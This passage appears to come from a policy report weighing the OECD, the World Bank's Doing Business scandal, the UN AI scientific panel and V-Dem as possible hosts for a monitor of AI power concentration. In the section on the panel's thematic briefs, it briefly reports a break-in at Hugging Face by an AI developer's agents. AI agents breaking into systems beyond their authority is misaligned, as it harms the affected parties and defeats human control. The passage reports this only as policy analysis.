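China is the most important non-member, belonging to neither the OECD nor GPAI. The policy database has entries on China, and the count of cloud regions includes Chinese ones, but no committee could send examiners to question the Chinese police about their use of cameras. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is not a member either. India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia take part in GPAI but have not joined the OECD.

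The OECD can invite non-members into particular programmes, though sometimes on terms that distort the results. In its 2018 PISA school tests, only Beijing, Shanghai and two prosperous provinces represented mainland China, and they ranked first. A monitor hosted by the OECD would face a similar choice between accepting a flattering sample and having no official Chinese data. Critics could also accuse it of letting rich Western countries judge a rival, a charge that a UN body with universal membership could answer more easily.

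### The Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's Doing Business report compared business regulation in 190 countries. Lawyers, accountants and officials in each country answered questions about a standard imaginary company, for instance how many days it would need to register. The Bank converted each answer into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (worst − y) / (worst − best)

Here y is the country's figure, and "worst" and "best" are fixed benchmarks. The Bank averaged the scores within each of ten areas, averaged the ten areas and ranked the countries on the result. If the worst time to register a company is 100 days and the best is zero, cutting the recorded time from 30 days to 20 adds 10 points to that measure. The measure is one of four in its area, so the change adds 2.5 points to the area's score and 0.25 to the overall score. Many countries had nearly equal scores, so even a change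 this small could move a country several places.

In 2017 the Bank was negotiating a capital increase and needed China's support. Chinese officials had complained for months that their country's rank, 78th, did not reflect its reforms. The new report, finished that October, ranked China 85th because similar countries had improved more. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) uses about 80,000 documents and more than three dozen interviews to reconstruct what happened next. It was written by lawyers at WilmerHale, the firm the Bank had hired to investigate.

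| Version of the ranking | China's rank |
|---|---|
| Previous year's report | 78 |
| New report, as approved for printing on October 16, 2017 | 85 |
| Trial calculation with Hong Kong's data added | 70 |
| New report, as published on October 31, 2017 | 78 |

Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked for the trial calculation. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected it for political reasons and asked for another solution. Staff considered using only the better of China's two surveyed cities, but that would have helped similar countries too. A few managers then looked for answers they could plausibly reinterpret, and changed three of them, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly one point and its rank by seven places. A manager told the investigators that the credit answer was ideal because experts disagreed about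 the law involved, which was unique to China.

The 2020 report listed the countries that had improved most, with Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who by then directed the department, told staff to move Jordan out of first place. An employee went to Jordan and found that its data were correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on how to do better in Doing Business. Djankov also ordered staff to withhold credit for three reforms in Azerbaijan, which removed it from the list.

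The investigators blamed pressure from above, fear of retaliation, the lack of written rules and the conflict of interest in both scoring countries and selling them advice. They found no evidence that Kim had directly ordered improper changes, and they did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her (niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*). The Fund's board kept her in office in October 2021, saying the review had not conclusively shown that she played an improper role.

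The Bank corrected the rankings in December 2020, more than three years after it published the false Chinese figure (BloombergQuint, *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*). Staff had raised their concerns with management only after Djankov left. The Bank discontinued the series in September 2021 after receiving the investigators' report (Press Herald). It had published the ranking since 2003, and readers lost the whole series, including the scores for countries whose data nobody had altered.

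### Which safeguards would have helped

The Bank's replacement, Business Ready, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It scores countries by topic but gives no overall rank, so governments have no single number to dispute. It surveys companies as well as experts, releases the underlying data, and has a public manual that sets out how staff must collect and check the data. A monitor should copy all of this. The OECD's *Corporate Reform and Management Excellence Agenda* (2026) shows that it already has some of the necessary safeguards.

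| Fault at the World Bank | Remedy | Position at the OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers saw ranks before publication | Keep drafts within the team | Governments often comment on drafts about themselves |
| No written rules on late changes | A public manual | A quality framework for statistics, which the OECD plans to modernise |
| Staff feared retaliation | Safe ways to complain | An ethics office and a procedure for investigations |
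| The Bank sold advice to countries it scored | Separate scoring from advice | Stricter vetting of some voluntary grants |

The last row is the weakest. The OECD has tightened its vetting of grants from private donors and non-member countries, but most of its voluntary funding has come from members, the governments a monitor would score. It also advises many of these governments. A monitor hosted there should not accept grants from a government for work on that government's own results.

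The OECD's external auditor, Portugal's supreme audit institution, has approved its accounts for 20 years running. That is reassuring about the OECD's finances, but a financial audit would not catch an altered score in the monitor. Members could ask an auditor to choose, say, 50 of the monitor's data points each year and trace each to its source.

Publication alone would probably not have exposed the changes to China's data, because the managers chose answers that a reasonable expert could defend. Many of a monitor's questions about governments, such as whether a court "effectively" supervises police use of AI, would be just as open to interpretation, so outsiders would need to see the first answer as well as the final one. The monitor could deposit its draft scores with an outside archive before any government or senior manager saw them, then publish a log of every later change, with the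 reason and the name of the person who approved it.

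## The UN scientific panel on AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026 to assess research on AI. Every UN member, including China, has one vote in the Assembly, so a monitor at the Panel would have wider standing than one at the OECD. The Panel has already reported on how few companies and countries build advanced AI, and no government had to approve the text. But it reviews other people's research and collects no data of its own, and it has to leave out military AI. It also belongs to an organisation that struggles to pay its bills.

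### Forty people and their rules

The General Assembly created the Panel in August 2025 with resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel must produce one summary report a year and can add "thematic briefs" when it thinks them necessary. Members serve in a personal capacity, so they represent neither a government nor an employer. Their three-year terms run from February 12, 2026, to February 11, 2029.

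More than 2,600 people applied. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, chose 40 of them, and the Assembly voted on his list as a whole. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading models, have two members each. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

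Other proposals would have given governments much more control over the Panel. Under a draft from May 2025, described in CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a committee of 20 would have chosen the members, and governments would have elected half of that committee. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a council of 40 governments alongside the experts. Developing countries wanted a channel for governments to guide the Panel, but richer countries fiercely opposed it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The final resolution has no such channel.

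The exclusion of military AI became stricter during the negotiations. The UN draft of June 2025 excluded military uses only from the scope of the resolution. The July draft extended the exclusion to the Panel's activities, and the Assembly kept that wording. A monitor at the Panel therefore could not report that one company supplies most of an army's AI. It could study the police, whom the resolution does not mention, but its authority to study intelligence agencies within a defence ministry could be disputed.

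Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the resolution does not require anyone to publish them, and it does not specify who judges a conflict or when a member must step aside. Four members have their main job at a large American technology company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel has not shown how it secures its independence. A monitor would need a public register of members' interests and a rule that nobody drafts findings about their own employer or country.

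Members have strong legal protection as UN "experts on mission". They promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, and they have immunity for what they say and write in that role. Companies in Malaysia sued Param Cumaraswamy, a UN expert on the independence of judges, after he told a magazine about complaints that business interests were manipulating the country's courts. In 1999 the International Court of Justice advised that he was immune. Andreas Georgiou, the Greek statistician, had no such protection. But immunity would not stop a government from ending a member's research grant, or a company from dismissing a member it employs.

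### The vote on the members

The United States let the resolution pass without a vote in August 2025, but it asked for a recorded vote on the Panel's members the following February. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN’s mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close links with Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank.

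The General Assembly has an advantage over the OECD, where any one member could block a monitor. No country has a veto in the Assembly, and the Panel first met less than three weeks after the United States lost the vote.

But a majority can also vote to restrict a monitor. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews its digital agreements at the session that begins in September 2027. Many governments use AI to watch their citizens. They could vote for narrower terms of reference and describe the change as a return to science, without needing to dispute a monitor's figures.

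### Concentration in the Preliminary Report

The Panel published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) on July 1, 2026, four months after its first meeting. Concentration is one of the main findings, and the Panel is most precise about market shares. It reports that a single provider has 80 percent or more of the world market at several steps in the AI supply chain, and it names TSMC, Nvidia and ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. In each of the markets for cloud services, the fast memory that AI chips need, and paid access to AI models, the three largest suppliers together have over 60 percent.

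A market in which one company holds 80 percent has an HHI of at least 6,400. A combined share of "over 60 percent" for three companies is much less informative. Shares of 20, 20 and 20 would contribute 1,200 to the HHI, while shares of 58, 1 and 1 would contribute 3,366. Readers therefore cannot tell whether these markets pass the American threshold of 1,800 for high concentration. The Panel could also repeat the phrase next year even if the combined share had risen from 61 to 90 percent.

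The figures for countries are more exact. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 percent. The Panel does not calculate an HHI, but these figures imply one of at least 4,100 for models and at least 5,850 for computing power. Model development is therefore somewhat less concentrated by country than computing power.

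The Panel describes the consequences of concentration with very different degrees of confidence.

| Subject | What the Panel claims | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | High concentration "can allow" firms to charge far more than their costs | Possibility |
| Accountability | Concentrated AI "could enable authoritarian capture" | Possibility |
| Democracy and rights, in the chapter on who builds AI | Concentration "raises concerns" if companies or states use AI without safeguards | Conditional |
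| Democracy, in the chapter on human rights | Power concentration is among the "foundational threats" to democratic society | Flat assertion |
| Surveillance | AI lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations | Flat assertion |

These differences might reflect the evidence, or only the habits of whoever drafted each chapter. The UN's climate panel avoids this uncertainty by defining its terms. For example, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent. The AI Panel has no such scale. The market shares it reports are based on published data from the OECD, Stanford's AI Index and a study of AI supercomputers, but it offers no measurement that connects those shares to a loss of democratic control.

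The Panel has figures for computing power, but not for the other four indicators proposed earlier for a monitor. It notes that developers gave selected organisations early access to models that are good at finding software flaws, but does not say how long that advantage lasted. It warns of "regulatory capture", in which companies come to control their regulators, but gives no figures on lobbying. It does not count state contracts or the agencies that use AI for surveillance. It also leaves out the investments that tie cloud companies to developers, which the FTC had described eighteen months earlier.

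The Panel plans briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI governance, among other subjects, but has not announced one on AI power concentration. It can still add subjects, and it says it is ready to take on tasks that member states set. A few governments could ask for a regular brief on concentration without waiting for a new resolution.

### Naming companies and states

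The resolution requires the Panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel may describe a problem, its likely consequences and the options, but it should not tell governments which option to choose. For example, it could report that three companies own 57 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, but it could not recommend breaking them up. This restriction suits a monitor, and the resolution does not prevent the Panel from naming a company or a state.

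The Panel named companies mainly for their market position or technical achievements. It named Nvidia as the dominant designer of AI chips and Anthropic as the developer of a model that finds software flaws. It did not name the company behind a chatbot involved in a teenager's suicide, or any government that uses AI to monitor its population. It cited a study of 37 countries which found that language models give more favourable ratings to countries with tighter control of the media, but it did not name any of those countries. The need for broad agreement among 40 people from every region may explain some of this caution.

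Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the Panel's definition of AI covers machines that "perceive, learn and act" but leaves out the people who build them. That omission would be a serious fault in a monitor, which exists to identify who is in control. But the objection is only partly fair, because the Panel also says that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and model releases.

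### What the Panel took from the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is the obvious model for the AI Panel. The IPCC assesses thousands of published studies and does no research of its own. Governments agree on the outline of each report and nominate authors. Experts review a first draft, and experts and governments review a second. Government delegates then meet the lead authors to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Approval requires consensus, but the authors can reject any wording that contradicts the underlying chapters.

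| | Climate panel | AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Source of evidence | Existing research | Existing research |
| Policy advice | Relevant, not prescriptive | Relevant, not prescriptive |
| Members | Governments | 40 individuals |
| Procedures | Set by a meeting of all member governments | Left open by the resolution |
| Approval of the summary | Governments, line by line | Panel members, by broad consensus |
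| Reporting cycle | Six to seven years | One year, plus briefs |

Line-by-line approval by governments would seriously damage a monitor that compared countries. At the IPCC's meeting in Berlin in April 2014, governments disagreed over graphs of emissions from countries grouped by income. Some feared that the graphs would weaken their position in climate negotiations, and the delegates removed them from the summary. The graphs remained in the full report, which far fewer people read. Governments would probably also remove a table of police forces that use AI to track people.

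Approval does make it hard for a government to call a climate summary propaganda a year later, because the government has accepted every line. The AI Panel gave up this major advantage. No government has accepted any of its findings, and the United States rejected the Panel before it had written anything.

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, is a separate project that began with the British government's AI summit in 2023. Its secretariat is at Britain's AI Security Institute, and about 30 governments nominate experts to advise its authors. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures* provided that the chair would decide if these advisers could not agree, so no government could block a finding. But the report focuses on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and the February 2026 edition had no section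 on market concentration, though the January 2025 edition did. A monitor of power concentration needs a fixed list of measures that its chair cannot shorten.

### Thematic briefs as a faster route

The Panel's first thematic brief shows that the Panel can work quickly. The brief covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents, part of a series of events between May and July 2026. The Panel released it on September 21, less than four weeks after METR published its investigation on August 26. The brief named OpenAI in its title, which suggests the Panel can link a company to a harmful event, at least when the company has already disclosed it. The UN did not review or approve the findings, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

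The Panel could work so fast because other people had already gathered the evidence. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* says the Panel relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. The resolution gives the Panel no right to demand documents, so a brief on concentration would also depend on outside estimates and could not establish the terms of a private cloud contract.

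Briefs also undergo less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Panel issued its first brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to keep earlier versions available after any update, which a monitor should also do with its data.

The co-chairs are already allowed to brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, so the Panel could publish a short brief on concentration before each of these meetings. It would need to use the same tables every time. If the Panel chooses its subjects freely, it will tend to follow the news, as it did in September, and a single brief on concentration would not show a trend.

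Guterres endorsed the September brief the day it came out, and 22 countries called for an independent body to supervise AI, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The countries' declaration came too soon for the brief to have caused it. Bengio also spoke at a Security Council meeting on AI that month. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* notes that, apart from government representatives, he was the only speaker from outside the industry, and complains that the meeting ignored the economic and political structures behind AI. The Panel has the attention of senior officials on the loss of human control over AI, but it has not yet tried to interest them in findings about who holds power.

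### The UN's shortage of cash

The Panel has no budget of its own. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources", which means without new money from the UN's regular budget. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, with help from other UN bodies. Three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit the first report, and they answered to the Panel on the content.

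The UN's resources are shrinking. Members owed a record $1.57 billion to the regular budget at the end of 2025, and in January 2026 Guterres warned that the UN could run out of cash by July. The United States, which is supposed to pay 22 percent of that budget and has been leaving other international bodies, owed by far the most. The UN's financial rules made the shortage worse by requiring it to credit unspent money to members, even when the money was unspent only because members had not paid.

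The Panel therefore depends on donations. In its first report, it thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a foundation set up by eBay's founder, and said it could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. No AI company was on the list, but the resolution encourages the private sector to contribute as long as the UN makes the gifts public. A monitor would need a stricter rule that excluded AI companies and their owners. It would also need more donors, because three of the Panel's first four are governments whose use of AI the monitor would have to measure.

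A regular brief would be cheap by UN standards, since a handful of analysts could produce it. Twenty governments could each promise 5 percent of the cost for ten years, so losing one would do little harm to the budget. But the Panel's members have other jobs, and their terms all end on the same day in 2029. The analysts would need contracts longer than the members' terms, and the incoming members would have to accept a list of measures they had not chosen.

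The Panel could also support a monitor based elsewhere. Its mandate to assess existing research would cover a monitor's published figures, just as it covers the AI Index. Experts from China, India, Brazil and the United States could check the method each year and publish any disagreements. A government might find it harder to dismiss the figures as foreign propaganda if one of its own scientists had accepted them.

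## V-Dem, a democracy index run from a university

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, scores how democratic almost every country is. It collects its own data every year from thousands of specialists, whereas the UN panel assesses other people's research. V-Dem is a leading example of expert coding, in which many specialists answer the same fixed questions and a statistical model combines their ratings. A monitor would need a method like this because no register records some of the most important facts about AI power, such as whether a parliament can really stop a president from misusing a surveillance system. V-Dem also gives powerful governments bad scores. But its budget has fallen sharply, and critics argue that some of the democratic decline it reports only reflects growing pessimism among its experts.

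### How ratings become a score

V-Dem tracks more than 600 variables. Some are facts that researchers look up, such as the date of an election. Others need judgement, so V-Dem asks experts multiple-choice questions about them. On academic freedom, for example, 0 means scholars are completely restricted and 4 means they are fully free. V-Dem aims for at least five experts per question in each country.

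A simple average of their answers would be misleading, because one expert's 3 may be another's 2. V-Dem therefore uses a model adapted from educational testing, according to NAISS's *V-Dem*, a profile by the Swedish organisation that provides the project's supercomputers. In simple form, the model is

P(rating ≤ k) = Φ(τ − βz)

- P(rating ≤ k) is the probability that a particular expert gives a rating of k or lower, where k is a point on the scale, such as 2.
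- z is the true level of freedom in that country and year, which nobody can observe directly. Zero is roughly average, and higher values mean more freedom.
- τ is the expert's threshold between k and the next point up. Strict experts have high thresholds.
- β measures how closely the expert's ratings follow the true level. If it is close to zero, the ratings are nearly random.
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50 percent and Φ(1) is about 84 percent.

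Suppose two experts rate academic freedom in a country where z is 0.5. Both have a β of 1, but one is lenient and the other strict.

| | Lenient expert | Strict expert |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold between 2 and 3 (τ) | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| τ − βz | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a rating of 2 or lower | 16% | 69% |
| Chance of a rating of 3 or 4 | 84% | 31% |

The model treats a 3 from the lenient expert and a 2 from the strict one as agreement, because each expert would probably give that answer at the same level of freedom. If both answer 2 the next year, the strict expert's answer adds little information. But the lenient expert had only a 16 percent chance of answering 2 or lower at the old level of freedom, and that answer becomes more likely than not only if the level, z, falls below −0.5. The model therefore lowers its estimate for the country.

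It also gives less weight to experts whose ratings barely respond to conditions. If z rises from −1 to 1, the lenient expert's chance of answering 2 or lower falls from 69 to 7 percent. With a β of 0.2, that chance would fall only from 38 to 24 percent.

The model has to estimate z, τ and β together. It can do this because several experts rate the same country, some rate more than one country, and many also rate short descriptions of imaginary countries. An expert who rates an imaginary country lower than everyone else does is probably strict. The model produces an estimate for each country and year, with a range of uncertainty.

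The model cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share. If five of them have read the same inaccurate newspaper story about a secret police database, they will agree, and the model's range of uncertainty will be misleadingly narrow.

### Who runs V-Dem

V-Dem's highest decision-making body consists of five principal investigators, according to *Organization and Management* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026). They work at the universities of Notre Dame and Texas in the United States, Oslo in Norway, and Gothenburg and Stockholm in Sweden. The V-Dem Institute, part of Gothenburg's political science department, collects and processes most of the data. Staffan Lindberg directed the institute from its founding in 2012 until 2025, and Steven Wilson took over in February 2026. Nine regional centres, from Latin America to Central Asia, support research closer to the countries being studied.

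V-Dem's core staff consists of the director and seven people, some of them part-time, who run the website, the finances and the yearly survey. Regional managers, mostly outside the institute, find suitable experts and check the data for problems. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 4,200 experts. About 61 percent were born or live in the main country they rate.

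Many of V-Dem's experts would be in danger if their government learned what they had written. V-Dem gives each expert a random username and keeps personal details on encrypted servers, separate from the ratings. A monitor of AI power concentration would need to give the same protection to sources such as a former police officer who describes a surveillance system. But anonymity makes it harder for V-Dem to answer its critics. After V-Dem downgraded India to an "electoral autocracy" in 2021, an economic adviser to the Indian prime minister co-wrote a paper criticizing V-Dem and two similar indices for relying on the opinions of a few unknown experts. V-Dem could publish its method in reply, but not the experts' names.

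The project has survived a change of headquarters. Notre Dame was one of its two founding hosts and ran the database until 2014, but Gothenburg gradually took over. Anyone can download the published data, so researchers elsewhere could continue the analysis if the institute closed, but they would need the list of experts to continue the survey. A monitor should therefore keep a second encrypted copy of its own list in another country.

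V-Dem also takes the unusual step of publishing disagreement among its leaders. Lindberg's team writes an annual *Democracy Report*, and since 2024 the other four principal investigators have added a commentary. In 2026 they endorsed the data and much of the analysis but called some of the report's conclusions about global decline overstated. They objected to its "inflated language", its neglect of uncertainty and its use of averages that give populous countries more weight. A monitor could copy this arrangement so that readers can see which findings its whole leadership accepts.

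### Eight years to the first full release

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2008 | The principal investigators begin work |
| May to December 2011 | Pilot study in 12 countries |
| March 2012 to autumn 2013 | Experts rate 167 countries and territories for the years 1900 to 2012 |
| January 2016 | First full release |
| Since then | A new release each spring |

A monitor that began in January 2027 and took as long as V-Dem did would publish its first full results in 2035. But it could skip much of V-Dem's early work. V-Dem's team had to build its own software and adapt the statistical model, and its experts rated more than a century of history. An AI monitor could use the existing tools and begin with the past few years.

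The pilot is still worth copying. The team chose two countries in each of six regions, one it expected to be easy to rate and one it expected to be hard, such as Mexico and Suriname. Nearly 100 experts supplied 461,000 ratings. The team used the results to drop or rewrite weak questions, and learned that each question needed more experts.

V-Dem currently collects its ratings in January, processes them in February and March, and publishes in March. An event in December therefore appears about three months later, and one in January about fourteen months later. The White House's September 2026 request that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold new models from British testers would appear in the March 2027 release, if V-Dem asked about such requests. By contrast, the UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in within weeks.

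More frequent surveys might not help much. According to the four principal investigators' commentary, the liberal democracy scores of 175 out of 179 countries showed no statistically significant change between 2024 and 2025, so asking the same experts every quarter would mostly measure noise. A monitor could instead survey all countries once a year and run an extra round for a single country after a major event, such as a new surveillance law. It would have to set the rule for extra rounds in advance, or governments could reasonably complain that it had singled them out.

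### Who pays

V-Dem cut its budget from 25 million Swedish kronor in 2024 to about 15 million (roughly $1.5 million) in 2025. Several grants were running out, and its main funder, the Swedish Research Council, had reduced its support. Lindberg told NAISS that V-Dem could keep collecting data, which takes only seven or eight full-time staff, but that the cuts threatened its research, especially on methods. Saving money on methods research is shortsighted, because the index's critics mainly attack its methods.

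The University of Gothenburg has contributed money throughout. The Research Council also funds V-Dem through Demscore, a national infrastructure that links it with other Swedish collections of social data. Demscore's current grant, number 2023-00160, seems to come from a funding round that awarded 965 million kronor to many kinds of research infrastructure for 2024 to 2028 (Swedish Research Council's *Decision published* (2023)). If so, V-Dem's most stable outside funding needs renewing by the end of 2028.

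Other funding is for narrower purposes. In November 2025 the Research Council funded two projects by V-Dem researchers, one for three years and one for four (V-Dem). The four-year project will study why voters tolerate attacks on democracy. Its entire budget of 6,786,350 kronor goes to Stockholm University (2025), so none of it will fund the yearly survey in Gothenburg.

Such grants are also hard to win. The Swedish Research Council approved 11 of 223 applications in what appears to be the same round (*Decision published*, 2025). Even V-Dem's use of a supercomputer depends on a temporary allocation, most recently for one year ending November 1, 2026 (NAISS's *Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem)*). A monitor hosted by V-Dem should have its own core funding, with part reserved for testing the method.

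These arrangements protect V-Dem from pressure by the US or Indian government better than from pressure by the Swedish government. The Research Council is a Swedish government agency, and the university is legally one too. Sweden, Denmark and Norway are also V-Dem's three highest-scoring countries. Nothing suggests that V-Dem favours Sweden, but if a monitor in Gothenburg praised the Swedish police's use of AI, it would seem more credible if it had funders in several other countries.

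V-Dem works only with funders that respect its independence and accept its methods (V-Dem's *Funders*). This rule does not exclude AI companies or their owners, but a monitor of AI power concentration would have to exclude them.

### The 2026 verdict on the United States

V-Dem's liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and limits on the executive. The American score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, the largest one-year drop in a series that goes back to 1789. The country's rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179, and V-Dem no longer classes it as a liberal democracy.

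| Part of the index | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's limits on the president | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| The courts' limits on the president | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Congress accounts for the largest of these falls. Nord and colleagues describe it as a loss of one-third, though their figures give 29 percent. Their evidence includes the president's 225 executive orders in 2025, when Congress passed only 49 laws, most of them minor. They also cite his dismissal of inspectors general, who investigate misconduct within agencies, from at least 17 agencies.

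A monitor of AI power needs to detect this kind of change, which does not show up in the HHI. If a president took personal command of every police AI system, a good expert survey would probably record weaker limits on the president. V-Dem already asks how likely Congress is to question or investigate illegal conduct by the executive, but it does not ask specifically about AI.

V-Dem's experts reassess elections only in election years, so the American score for 2025 still relies on the elections of 2024. Lindberg called the midterm elections of November 2026 a critical test (University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies*), and V-Dem's assessment of them should enter the data in spring 2027. A similar rule would be dangerous in an AI module, because a government can change how it uses a surveillance system at any time.

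Right-wing opponents sometimes call V-Dem "Soros-funded" (Stelter, 2026, *US downgraded in democracy index as press freedom concerns grow*) because the foundation started by the financier George Soros is one of its many funders. Others include the European Commission, the World Bank and the US National Science Foundation. The label is not evidence that any rating is wrong, or that one donor could have influenced thousands of experts. But it is easy to repeat, and few people will read a technical manual to check it. Freedom House, an American organisation that also rates countries, has relied far more heavily on a single government.

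Any donor to a monitor will have critics. The monitor can limit the damage by publishing the size and purpose of each grant, so that a critic who names one funder has to admit how little it paid.

### Did democracy decline, or did the experts change?

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng challenged the evidence for a worldwide decline in democracy. They looked at indicators that require less judgement than expert-coded scores, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and attacks on journalists. Together, these indicators showed little sign of a global decline over the previous decade, although expert-coded scores had fallen.

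Little and Meng considered two explanations. Leaders might have switched to subtler methods that simple counts miss, or experts might have become more pessimistic. After years of headlines about dying democracies, an expert might give a 2 for conduct that would once have earned a 3. Little and Meng thought the second explanation was simpler but could not rule out the first.

V-Dem's model corrects for one expert who is stricter than the others, but it cannot easily detect that all of them have become stricter together. In the earlier example, the lenient expert had a 16 percent chance of answering 2 or lower. That chance rises to 31 percent if the expert's threshold rises from −0.5 to 0 while freedom (z) stays the same, or if z falls from 0.5 to 0 while the threshold stays the same. If every expert's threshold rises this way, the ratings look exactly as they would if freedom had declined.

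Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argued that Little and Meng's indicators cover only part of democracy, and that choosing and interpreting supposedly objective facts also takes judgement. For instance, a government may jail no journalists because it has already frightened every newspaper into silence. They also found little evidence in V-Dem's data that experts had become more pessimistic.

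The reply makes a large bias less likely but does not rule out a small one, and the worldwide change is also small. The average liberal democracy score across countries fell from 0.374 in 2024 to 0.372 in 2025. Little and Meng's objection is much weaker against the American result, because a gradual change in mood would not normally lower one country's score by 0.18 in a single year while leaving nearly all the others about the same.

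American experts may have had a more personal reason for pessimism, though. About 77 percent of V-Dem's experts worldwide have a doctorate, and many of those who rate the United States probably work at universities, which the administration was threatening with funding cuts. They were well placed to see what was happening, but they were not neutral. The dismissals and executive orders are useful evidence because anyone can check them without trusting the experts.

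The problem could be worse for AI, because opinions about it change quickly. After an event like the Hugging Face break-in, specialists everywhere might judge the same police system more harshly than they had a month earlier. A monitor should therefore ask its experts to rate the same hypothetical cases every year. If their ratings of an unchanged case fall, their standards have changed. The monitor should also pair each question of judgement with a fact. For example, it could report answers to "how effectively do courts supervise police use of AI?" beside the number of warrants that courts refused.

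### What an AI module would need

The closest existing work is the Digital Society Project, which has used V-Dem's experts and statistical model since 2019 to study politics and the internet. Wilson, the V-Dem Institute's new director, was one of its founders. Its questions cover online censorship, surveillance, disinformation and content regulation in the years since 2000. A monitor of AI power concentration could use several of them with only modest changes.

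| The Digital Society Project asks | An AI module could ask |
|---|---|
| How comprehensively does the government monitor political content on social media? | How comprehensively do police and intelligence agencies use AI to identify or track people? |
| Could the government filter the internet, whether or not it does? | Could the government combine its AI systems to track any individual, whether or not it does? |
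| Does the state regulate online content itself or leave this to private companies? | Does the state run its most important AI systems itself or depend on suppliers? |

The second question is particularly useful because it separates what a government is able to do from what it currently does. A government may build a powerful system and use it lawfully for years, until a new leader abuses it. A survey of current abuse alone would not reveal the danger until then.

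The module would also need questions about who is in command, such as whether the head of government could order the tracking of a political opponent without anyone else's approval. On a scale from 0 to 4, a 0 might mean that the leader could do so alone and in secret, and a 4 that a court would have to approve the order and could punish officials who acted without its approval. Experts would need separate questions about what the law requires and what officials actually do.

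Finding the experts would be hard, because forty countries with five experts each would require 200 people who understand both the technology and the local security services. Suitable candidates include defence lawyers, investigative journalists, auditors and former officials. Many AI specialists have worked for the companies that sell these systems, so the module would need declarations of interest and a rule barring experts from rating their own clients. The search might turn up only one or two qualified people in some countries, and publishing no score there would be better than letting them guess.

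Rating companies would require a different survey, because V-Dem's unit is a country in a given year. A company version might ask whether a developer's board could overrule its chief executive, or whether one person could secretly change the instructions given to a model. Current employees would know most, but confidentiality agreements and owning shares in the company would discourage them from answering candidly. Former employees could speak more freely, though their knowledge would soon be out of date. Because there are only a few dozen leading developers, a company might also be able to work out who had rated it. It would be safer to start by coding the developers' charters, shareholder agreements and public filings.

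A module on governments could be ready much sooner. If money were available in early 2027, a team could test the questions in 12 countries that year, add the best of them to V-Dem's survey in January 2028, and publish in March. That timetable assumes the institute could take on the work with a core staff of eight.

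## Stanford's AI Index and Internet Observatory, and Epoch AI

V-Dem measures power by asking specialists for their judgement. Stanford University's annual AI Index mostly counts things like models, chips and data centres. Many of its figures come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research group outside any university. Both have published for years without serious trouble from a government. But the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of social media, had lost most of its staff by 2024 after lawsuits, congressional demands and a shortage of money, although no court ordered it to close.

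### Who runs and pays for the AI Index

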